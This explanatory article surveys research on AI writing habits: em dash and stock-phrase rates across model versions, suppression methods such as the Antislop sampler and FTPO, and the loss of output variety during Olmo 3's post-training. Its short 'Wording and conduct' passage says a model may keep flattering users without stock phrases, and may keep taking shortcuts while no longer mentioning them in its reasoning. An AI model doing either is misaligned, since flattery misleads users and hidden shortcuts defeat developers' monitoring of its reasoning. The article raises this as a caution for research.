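Em dashes fell by 99% from one Claude model to the next, but the number of tells fell by 4%. Opus 5.5's overall choice of words moved closer to human writing, while Astra's moved further away. Astra's divergence was 8% higher than that of its OpenAI predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Druck found that Astra was also further from human writing than GPT-4.1, which used the most em dashes in Freeburg's test. A model can evidently stop overusing em dashes while its vocabulary becomes less human.

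Many of the habits changed between versions, but there were no fewer of them. Sol and Astra shared only 45% of the tells that Druck found in them. Sol wrote "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra wrote "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, and "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers. Сизов notes that Opus 5.5 now avoids saying that something is "not X" but Y, and often says that it is "more than X" instead.

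The largest of these multiples call for some caution, because when people hardly ever use a phrase, a few more or fewer examples in the human articles can change the ratio a lot. The mannered-prose scores have a different weakness, which is that one of the models under study did the grading. Neither problem affects the em dash figures, and the articles are available for anyone who wants to recount.

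Druck reports that 11 well-known tells weakened by 21% to 50% across all three model families. This fits the idea that companies correct the habits people complain about, while other habits drift as a by-product of the rest of training. But a habit has to be conspicuous to become well known, so some of these would probably have faded with any large change to the models.

### What caused the fall

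Druck told Franzen his guess is that the companies test for particular habits and try to remove them. The study compares finished models and does not identify what changed in their training. A developer could have penalised em dashes in the reward, removed them from the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, changed the text the base model learned from, or added an instruction to a system prompt.

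Opus 5.5 still writes some em dashes, especially in chat, so its finished text isn't going through a filter that replaces every one. Freeburg sent requests directly to the models without a system prompt, so GPT-5.4's low default rate probably comes from its weights.

Arena's figures also suggest that more than one mark was involved in Anthropic's case. Semicolons fell by 73%, from 6.10 to 1.64 per 1,000 words, and the average sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.0. If training had discouraged only the em dash, semicolons should have become more common, since they are a natural substitute. Perhaps Anthropic discouraged both marks, or perhaps it trained the model towards shorter sentences, which leave fewer places for either. A general push for brevity is less likely, because the average answer grew from 453 words to 481.

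The companies could largely settle the question by reporting the em dash rate after each stage of training. OpenAI described the reward behind the goblins, but neither company has published anything comparable about the em dash.

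## Removing stock phrases and sentence patterns

A program can find every em dash in a text, but many other habits that annoy readers are harder to identify. Some are fixed phrases, such as "voice barely above a whisper", and others are sentence patterns that a model can fill with any words. A few are so diffuse that readers notice only that the text is tiring. Researchers can now remove fixed phrases almost completely, but it is hard to decide what training should remove when the patterns are looser.

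### Finding a phrase and backing up

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built tools for finding and suppressing overused phrases, which they call "slop". They start by making a separate list for each model. The model writes 2,000 pieces from creative writing prompts, and a program compares the frequency of each word or phrase $p$ in them with its frequency in human text:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}.$$

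For Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the ratio was 85,513 for the name "Elara" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" (the program skips small words such as "against"). Models from the same family had similar lists, but the lists differed between families.

Some of the ratios for single words are inflated because they compare the model's fiction with general human text, and human novelists also use "stammered" more than journalists do. The comparison for phrases is fairer because the human text consists of stories from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg.

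The crudest way to block a phrase is token banning, which makes the phrase's first token almost impossible everywhere. If "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", banning it also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat". Paech and colleagues' sampler instead waits until the whole phrase has appeared. It then returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability, and draws again:

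$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}.$$

The strength $s$ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which amounts to a ban. Before the new draw, a filter drops any token much less likely than the most likely one. If the same token comes up again, the sampler keeps the phrase.

This allows a discouraged word where nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and at one point "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "mural", has 0.0005. At $s = 0.2$, "tapestry" falls to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times as likely as "mural", so the filter drops "mural" and the model can still write "tapestry". In the researchers' tests, a strength of 0.4 worked best. It removed 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when a prompt required them.

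At full strength the sampler removed every listed phrase, even with a list of 8,000, and GPT-5 graded the writing slightly higher than before. Token banning with the same list cut the grade from 68 to 28 out of 100. The sampler is slow because each time it returns to an earlier token, it discards the text generated since. A list of 1,000 phrases reduced the text produced per second by 69%, and a list of 8,000 reduced it by 96%. Few companies would need lists that long, but even a much smaller loss of speed is expensive for a service with millions of users.

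### Training at a single token

To avoid this cost, Paech and colleagues trained the suppression into the model's weights with a method they call Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each time the sampler backs up, it produces a training example containing the text so far, the token that began the unwanted phrase, and several acceptable alternatives. If the text ends with "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

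The loss works directly on the scores $z$ behind the token probabilities. For a rejected token $r$ and a set of alternatives $C$, its main part is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,m - (z_c - z_r)}\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \frac{m - (z_c - z_r)}{m}\right)\right).$$

Lowering this loss raises each alternative's score relative to the rejected token's. The weight $w_c$ shrinks as the alternative's lead grows, and it reaches zero when the lead equals the margin $m$, so training stops increasing the lead at that point.

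Two penalties limit other changes to the model. The first applies to the scores of the rejected token and the alternatives. It is zero for changes within a small range and grows with the square of any change beyond that range. The second grows with the square of any change in the scores of all remaining tokens.

The penalties apply to scores rather than probabilities because changing one token's probability changes the others. If training cut the probability of "Elara" from 60% to nearly zero, the other tokens would share the freed 60%. With their scores unchanged, each would become about 2.5 times as likely. A KL penalty would counteract this departure from the reference model, disturbing tokens unrelated to the problem.

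Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on Gemma 3 12B. Language models graded the writing. The vocabulary column shows how varied the vocabulary was relative to the model before either method was applied.

| Training | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
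| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

DPO removed fewer phrases than FTPO and did more harm, especially in stories of about 30,000 tokens, where repetition can build up. DPO also lowered the model's score on school mathematics by two to four points from 88.8%, while FTPO kept it within about a point of that value. On Mistral Small, another open model, FTPO removed 89% of a list of 1,000 phrases. It removed only 66% on Llama 3.3 70B, which deteriorated so easily that the researchers trained only its output layer.

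The restraints account for much of this success. When the researchers raised the margin so far that training hardly ever stopped pushing the scores apart, FTPO removed 98% of the phrases, but the quality grade fell to 20. When they constrained the scores of the rejected token and the alternatives more tightly, quality rose to 70, but FTPO removed only 56% of the phrases. The default settings, which removed 85% in this test without lowering quality, are therefore a compromise, and a developer would have to find new settings for each model.

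The suppression rate also counts only the listed phrases. A model that replaced "Elara" with another stock name would score just as well, although the vocabulary figures suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. Training towards several alternatives at once probably helps prevent it. Graphite found that habits change from one version of a model to the next, so a developer would have to keep making new lists.

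### Whole answers as a blunt target

A reward for a whole answer doesn't identify the words that earned it. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an answer $y$ with reward $r(y)$ changes the weights in the direction

$$\big(r(y) - b\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $b$ is the average reward for answers to the same prompt and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in the weights that most increases what follows it. The same factor, $r(y) - b$, applies to every token. If a story of 600 tokens loses points for a cliché of five, training also pushes down the other 595.

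Penalizing whole stories for containing a cliché also makes their other words less likely. Over many stories, most of these effects cancel out because the same words also appear in stories without the cliché, but they don't cancel for anything that tends to accompany it. Suppose that 40% of a model's stories contain a quiet, intimate scene, and that half of those stories, but no others, use "voice barely above a whisper". If training eliminated every story containing the phrase, 20 of every 100 stories would disappear, and the share with an intimate scene would fall from 40% to 25%. Replacing the phrase where it begins leaves the share at 40%, because the scene is already under way. FTPO is meant to preserve the share in this way, since the rejected token and its alternatives all continue the same text.

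Paech and colleagues' comparison with DPO doesn't test the argument against whole-answer rewards, however. They trained DPO on the same single-token choices as FTPO, so the difference in damage must come from how the two losses treat each token and its neighbours. DPO raises the probability of one alternative per example instead of several, and keeps separating it from the rejected token long after it has become the more likely of the two. The argument follows from the arithmetic, but this experiment doesn't estimate how much damage whole-answer rewards would do.

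Training at one token also requires a point where the unwanted phrase begins and a good alternative exists. "Elara" has such a point, but the pattern "It's not X, it's Y" doesn't, because its opening word also begins many ordinary sentences and the preceding text may not show which kind is coming. For this pattern, Paech and colleagues used only the sampler, with a search pattern that leaves blanks for X and Y. This reduced the pattern's rate in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to zero, but did not change the model's weights.

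### "Not X but Y"

Such sentences belong to a wider family that rhetoricians call epanorthosis, in which a speaker corrects their own statement, often to replace it with a grander one. *Artificial Epanorthosis* counts three common English forms of it in short texts by three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and in human writing from seven genres. The forms are "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y", and the version split over two sentences, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation."

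| Genre | People, per 10,000 words | Claude models, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |

The models used the figure of speech about twice as often as people did in speeches, but only about a sixth as often in informal answers. A single target rate for all writing would therefore make one of these genres worse. But the evidence is weak, because only these two differences reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the seven genres tested. The human speeches also include addresses by Jefferson and Lincoln, so some of the difference in speeches may be due to their age.

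The counting program's errors are a bigger problem. Two people checked an Italian version of the program by hand on 206 passages. The corrections it reported were real 82% of the time in model text but only 17% of the time in human text, because people mostly use "not" and "but" for ordinary contrast. If the English program made errors at the same rates, the models' overuse in speeches would be about elevenfold instead of twofold. In informal answers, the true rates would be about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for the models, so the underuse would nearly vanish. This rough calculation ignores corrections that the program missed, but it shows that the apparent difference between models and people depends heavily on who or what does the counting.

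The two people also often disagreed with each other. Before they discussed the difficult cases, their labels matched for 66% of the passages, which is only fair agreement after correcting for chance. Training can't teach a distinction more precisely than the labels mark it. "The bridge failed not from overload but from corrosion" has the same form as the sentence about the course, but it contains information an engineer can use. A penalty on the form removes both sentences. It also leaves the model free to make the same empty point in other words, as Claude Opus 5.5 seems to do with "more than X".

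### Turning the figure down

The study tried several ways of reducing the figure in Italian, where the models used it even more. One was DPO on 570 pairs, each with an emphatic answer and a plain version of it. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but its rate in new texts rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 797 of the plain answers cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. SFT cannot mark the figure as bad, but this model used it so often that its absence from the examples was a strong signal. The SFT run also used more examples and trained more weights than the DPO run, so the comparison is uneven.

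A rate of 1.7 is far below the human rate. But the fine-tuning stored its changes in a small set of additional weights, and multiplying these weights by a number between 0 and 1 applies the changes partially. The table shows how often the figure occurs per 10,000 words at five values of this multiplier.

| Strength of the added weights | Speeches | Promotional text | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
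| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| People | about 14 | no figure | about 12 |

At a setting of 0.75, the pattern appears in argumentative text at the human rate but disappears from speeches. None of these settings suits both genres, and in promotional text a weak setting made the pattern more common. Each rate comes from only 12 short texts, so that rise, to 96.0, may be chance. The human rate for argument comes from one author, the eighteenth-century writer Cesare Beccaria.

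A simpler method, a one-line instruction to write affirmatively, lowered the Claude models' average rate from 56.9 to 17.2 per 10,000 words in argument and from 39.6 to 10.9 in speeches. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the pattern altogether, while Haiku's rate only about halved. The study describes the new averages as roughly the human rate, but if the three models wrote similar amounts, Haiku still used the pattern about 50 times per 10,000 words in argument, and none of them wrote at the human rate.

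Choosing the plainest of six answers reduced the figure by about two thirds, and having a model rewrite its draft reduced it to zero. None of these experiments checked whether the texts still meant the same, and a rewrite that deletes every correction will sometimes delete one the argument needs.

### Prose that is hard to follow

Some habits don't use the same words each time. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that psychologists have linked to slower or more difficult reading. These include nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), strings of three or more nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"), and things described as doing what only people or animals do ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail"). They also include rare word pairs, clauses that omit an optional "that", and long distances between grammatically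 related words.

The researchers collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models and compared them with film subtitles, Stack Exchange posts and student essays. The nine most advanced models all used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. In conversation, most of the nine also put grammatically linked words farther apart and used more strings of nouns and more clauses without "that".

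To check whether the subject matter had forced these choices, Clark and colleagues had a program translate the models' sentences into Japanese and back. This keeps most of the content but replaces the wording, so if a construction disappears, the model could have avoided it. Most of the difficult constructions became rarer. Machine translation makes any text plainer, but it changed the Llama models' writing much less, so translation alone can't explain the result.

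A list of overused phrases would miss most strange word combinations, because each may occur only once. Readers may also find a text exhausting even if they accept each sentence. These habits can still change between model versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, though the difference exceeded the margin of error in only eight. The study counted features of the models' texts and did not measure how well people understood them.

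Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training for mathematics and programming, which rewards correct answers and encourages brevity. They tested part of this idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Each event had a longer and a shorter correct wording, for example with and without "that", and people use both depending on the context. With a penalty on length and no KL penalty, the trained models left out "that" more than 98% of the time. With neither penalty, some runs always produced the short form and others never did.

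The tilted distribution predicts both results. If the shorter wording uses one fewer token and each token reduces the reward by $c$, training multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by $e^{c/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.7 when $c = \beta$, and it grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero for any fixed $c > 0$. When $c$ and $\beta$ are both zero, the objective favours neither wording, so the outcome depends on chance.

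The models also began to omit "that" after "sure" and "so", which had not appeared in training, and without the KL penalty they shifted toward the shorter of two ways to express possession. They showed no such shift in three other unrelated constructions. The experiment shows that a company trying to save tokens could accidentally change its model's grammar. It doesn't establish why commercial models write densely, and training on human ratings has mostly made answers longer.

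### What Anthropic leaves to prompts

When a habit is hard to define for training, a developer can describe it to the model instead. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for people who build products on the model, says the model's prose has few stock phrases but is sometimes denser than its predecessor's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. The guide recommends an instruction against "mannered prose", which Graphite also graded. The instruction contrasts "a dial worth turning" with "a parameter worth varying" and tells the model to use a literal phrase when one is available. The guide says a shorter version, "Please remove all mannered prose", also tends to work.

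Two examples and a definition can cover thousands of unlisted phrases if the model can recognise the quality they share. But the instruction omits sentence length and paragraph breaks, the guide's two signs of density. Anthropic also gives no figures for the instruction's effect.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the guide to the previous model, addresses a different kind of dense writing. After long tasks, that model could report its results in arrow chains, technical shorthand and references to reasoning the user had never seen. The suggested prompt asks for complete sentences and ends, "If you have to choose between short and clear, choose clear." The problem resembles the compression Clark and colleagues describe, although Anthropic doesn't say what caused it.

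Prompts like these can stay in use after newer models no longer have the habit they were meant to correct. Earlier Claude models used too much bold type and too many bullet points in chat, so developers wrote rules against both. Fable 5.1 tends to format too little, and Anthropic now advises developers to delete those rules or replace them with guidance on when formatting helps.

Anthropic also uses prompts to discourage some individual words. In the Claude apps, Fable 5.1's system prompt tells the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). The stated reason is that such words sound disingenuous. Paech and colleagues warn that naming unwanted words in an instruction can backfire by drawing the model's attention to them. This seems less of a risk with recent models, since Sonnet and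 Opus stopped using epanorthosis after an instruction that quoted its usual forms. But the instruction in the Claude apps doesn't apply to products that other companies build on the model.

### Wording and conduct

If a model overuses the name "Elara" in stories, removing the name solves the problem. But when a phrase reflects what the model is doing, the behaviour may continue without the phrase. A model that no longer writes "Great question" may flatter its users just as much. The same risk would apply to the reasoning that models write before they answer. If training penalised a model for writing there that it was taking a shortcut, the model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Developers who read the reasoning for signs of misconduct could not tell from the words alone which had happened.

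## Olmo 3 and the variety lost at each stage of training

A model can stop using stock names and phrases and still tell nearly the same story every time. This broader loss of variety, called mode collapse, often follows post-training, and researchers disagree about which stage causes it. Few developers release model checkpoints from between stages. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3 and also published the training data, so outsiders can track the loss of variety from one stage to the next.

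### Thirteen versions of one model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model and twelve models trained from it in three lines. The three Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and was followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The three Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same stages, but their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

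Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries, mathematics and programming to short stories and questions on which people's values differ. The main measure, semantic variety, relies on a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers, $e_i$, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. For $K$ answers,

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

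With 16 answers, this is an average across 120 pairs. A $D$ near 0 means the answers have much the same content, and a $D$ near 1 means they have little in common. The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. If the 16 answers fell into two unrelated groups of eight identical ones, the score would be 2. The researchers also measured variety of wording by counting distinct words and short word sequences, adjusting for length, and used another program to judge whether answers contradicted one another.

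### Where the variety went

The table shows how semantic variety changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT reduced variety the most in both of the lines that used it. It trains a model to copy the frequencies in its examples, so a narrow set of examples produces a narrow model. Karouzos and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to the make-up of the data. Think and Instruct went through the same methods in the same order but lost their variety at different points, and the sharpest loss followed training on examples from only two teachers. The researchers advise developers who value variety to collect examples from several models.

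The evidence that SFT doesn't inherently reduce variety is stronger than the table suggests, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. The Think model had 38% of the original variety left by then, and SFT on the broader data raised this to 62%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model, and that it can move a model that is too uniform or too varied towards the frequencies in its examples.

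The same detail makes it harder to tell which feature of the data mattered. Instruct's examples came from more sources, but they also left out the reasoning and included requests to use software tools. The model trained on them had also already been through one round of SFT. Nobody trained two copies of the base model that differed only in the number of teachers. The researchers mostly write that the loss "co-varies" with the data, which is all the comparison can show, although their abstract says that data composition determines it.

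DPO removed 37% of the variety that Instruct still had and 11% of what Think still had. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had become so uniform that the preferred and rejected answers in its training pairs were both close to what it already wrote, so DPO had little difference to train on. But the two models also trained on different pairs, and Instruct's included longer conversations and comparisons that GPT models had judged.

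Both lines ended with about a third of the base model's variety. This suggests that the data affected when variety was lost more than how much remained. The researchers think that preserving more of it would probably require a different training objective as well as broader examples.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but they also changed much less than Instruct and Think in other ways. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. In story writing they kept all of the base model's variety and won about half of their comparisons with it, as expected, since none of their rewards concerned stories. The result is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning with a reward for style. The kind of reward also made some difference. The RL-Zero models trained to pass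 programming tests kept 88% of the base model's variety, and the one trained to follow checkable instructions kept 99%.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning first made Think's answers so alike by having the Think models answer without it. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but variety stayed about as low, so the cause lies in the weights rather than the format of the answer.

### Varied words, similar stories

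Averaged over all tasks, semantic variety fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, while variety of wording stayed level or rose. The contrast was greatest in the short stories.

| Short stories | Base model | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic variety | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of different stories in 16 | 6.9 | about 2.6 |
| Variety of wording | 0.23 | 0.80 |

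If all 16 stories are about a lonely lighthouse keeper who finds an old letter and forgives his brother, they can still differ in names, images and phrasing. They would then score high on a count of distinct words but low on a measure of variety in meaning. The base model's low score for wording may also come partly from repetition within a story, a common fault in base models. The trained models' stories were not copies of one another, since the program that detects contradictions still found conflicts between their details, more so for Think than for Instruct.

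GPT-4.1 mini preferred the stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's in more than 97% of each model's comparisons. A judge who reads one story from each model can tell which is better written, but not whether it resembles that model's other fifteen. Preference ratings used for training have the same limitation, because no rater sees enough answers to the same prompt to get tired of them. Only someone who reads many answers, such as a teacher whose class uses the same chatbot, can notice the sameness. Vocabulary checks, like the one Paech and colleagues used after removing stock phrases, would not detect it either.

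Some of the lost variety was just mistakes, since wrong answers differ from one another more than right ones do. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured variety among the correct answers alone. On one programming test, less than 10% of the narrowing remained, so nearly all of it came from getting rid of mistakes. In mathematics 57% to 64% remained, and on a test of following format instructions 83% did. Stories have no correct answer, so the same check can't show how much of their lost variety was bad writing.

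### A target with one peak

Other researchers think the objective would narrow a model whatever the data. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) worked out what a model would write if training with a KL penalty succeeded completely. Dividing the tilted distribution's probability for one answer by its probability for another gives

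$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears and the answers keep their old ratio at any $\beta$, as "Certainly!" and "Great question." did in the earlier example. If the rewards differ, the ratio changes exponentially with the difference. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. The same arithmetic turns raters' slight preferences into verbal habits. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that, in general, the usual settings make a narrow model optimal. Better data collection or longer training can't produce variety when the objective's optimum is narrow.

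The formula also gives the exact reward at which two answers become equally common:

$$r(y_2) - r(y_1) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

Suppose a model opens 90% of its answers with "Certainly!" and 10% by going straight to the point, and a company wants an even mix. At $\beta = 0.05$, the direct opening needs a reward 0.11 higher than the other's. If its reward is only 0.05 higher, it appears in 23% of answers, and if it is 0.2 higher, in about 86%. Few reward models are accurate enough to land in the middle of that range, so training tends to heavily favor one opening.

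GX-Chen and colleagues show that the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence narrows a model only when the model is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks. A large network can match a target with several peaks under either order. If it ends up with one peak, the most likely reason is that the target had only one. This account corrects the common view, which Lambert shares, that reinforcement learning narrows a model because of the order.

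Their remedy changes the reward. Among all answers that score above some threshold, training picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, $z$, and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The extra term cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ in the tilted distribution, so every good answer becomes equally likely. In their experiments, this improved the quality and variety of language models' answers. However, a style shared by more of the good answers is still more likely overall. If a thousand acceptable answers use lists and ten use plain paragraphs, the ideal solution still produces lists a hundred times as often.

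### Five styles of the same answer

A small experiment shows the narrowing directly in style. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a model that solved database problems in five styles, which a program could tell apart by how each answer began. They then trained it with a common reinforcement learning algorithm and an ordinary KL penalty, and drew 32 answers to each question. The starting model had used all five styles, but after training most answers were in a single style.

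GX-Chen's target doesn't easily explain this result. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the ideal solution at a small $\beta$ makes each style's share proportional to its starting share times the fraction of its answers that are correct. If five styles each start at 20%, and one is right 70% of the time and the others 60%, the more accurate style should end at about 23%. So unless one style was far more accurate than the rest, the target still included all five, and the model lost four of them while training toward it.

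Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) describe how that can happen in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a model that chooses among a few outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ and learns only from the average reward. Let $a_i$ be the reward for outcome $i$ minus the current average. Then during training

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

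so each outcome's push is proportional to how common it already is. Take two styles that are always right, one at 50% and the other at 30%, with wrong answers making up the remaining 20%. Both have $a = 0.2$, but the more common style gets a push of 0.10 and the other only 0.06. The gap between them widens although they are equally good. It widens more and more slowly as the wrong answers disappear, because $a$ shrinks towards zero. Sinha and colleagues cancel the effect by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears among the sampled answers.

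The claim that collapse is inevitable under the usual objective seems too strong for real training runs. Olmo 3's final stage had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, yet the variety in Think's output rose slightly during that stage. The derivation also assumes that a model stores a separate score for each style, which real networks don't do.

Li and colleagues attribute the lost variety to the direction of the KL divergence. When they reversed it, the model kept more of its styles. But the reversed penalty samples answers from the original model and trains the new one to keep them probable, which amounts to a little SFT on the model's own earlier writing. Regular practice of all five styles would help to preserve them under either explanation.

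### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this *typicality bias*, the reward contains a bonus for answers that a base model already finds likely:

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

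Here $u(y)$ stands for the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ for the strength of the bias. In the tilted distribution, the bonus becomes an extra power of the reference model's probability,

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

Among equally good answers, this works like a lower temperature. If $\alpha = \beta$, it has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, so the most common opening becomes more likely even though nobody thinks it is better. Unlike in GX-Chen's equal-reward case, the ratios between these answers change. The more familiar answer gains probability whenever there is a tie, which happens often in creative writing.

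To measure $\alpha$, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings, with both answers in each pair rated equally correct. The answer that a base model found more likely tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, with an $\alpha$ of 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did. Neither figure is plausibly due to chance. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose is probably more likely under a base model, so part of the bonus may reflect quality.

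The size of the effect on a trained model is also uncertain. The researchers measured likelihood as an average per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For a 300-token answer, 0.57 per token corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.0019. That makes the exponent 1.02 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.19 at $\beta = 0.01$, which would narrow a model only a little. For a 20-token joke, the exponents at those values of $\beta$ are 1.29 and 3.85. Typicality bias may therefore matter much more for short answers, or for training with a very weak penalty.

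Raters also cannot directly explain why Olmo 3 lost most of its variety during SFT, which involves no ratings. They may have contributed indirectly, because the teacher models that wrote the SFT examples had themselves been through post-training, and any narrowness they picked up there would have passed into the examples.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with a probability, as if the model were sampling from everything it might write. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, so asking for a range of jokes about coffee should produce a range, while asking for a single joke produces one particular joke.

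In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary prompt and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. More capable models gained more. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 for American states in this way, its stated probabilities were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text, whereas ordinary requests kept producing California and Texas.

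The probabilities may not be the important part of verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking for all the answers in one list. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o's coverage after up to 1,000 answers was 94.1% with the plain list and 92.0% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that verbalized sampling had an advantage over plain lists for poems, stories and jokes, where the results may well differ from those on simple questions.

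Either way, much of the variety is evidently still in the weights. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but the only inference-time change they tried was removing the model's reasoning. The remedy is inefficient because the model writes five stories for every one a user reads, and it doesn't let the company control which styles appear among the five.

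### Steering a narrowed model

Many companies would accept a narrow default style if users could still get another by asking, but models don't always comply fully. In Freeburg's test, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped using em dashes when told to, while GPT-4.1 only used fewer.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested how a model's responsiveness changes as training pushes it harder in one direction. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that puts the group first and one that puts the individual first. For six such contrasts, they trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose the same side every time, in both directions. They then gave the models new questions, some with an instruction to follow a stated principle and some without.

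The models soon chose the trained side almost every time by default. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. This loss of flexibility appeared with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and under DPO and RLHF it was worse when the KL penalty was weaker. It extended to subjects the training questions had not covered. When the models answered in their own words, they could still argue for the other side later in training, but eventually that ability declined too.

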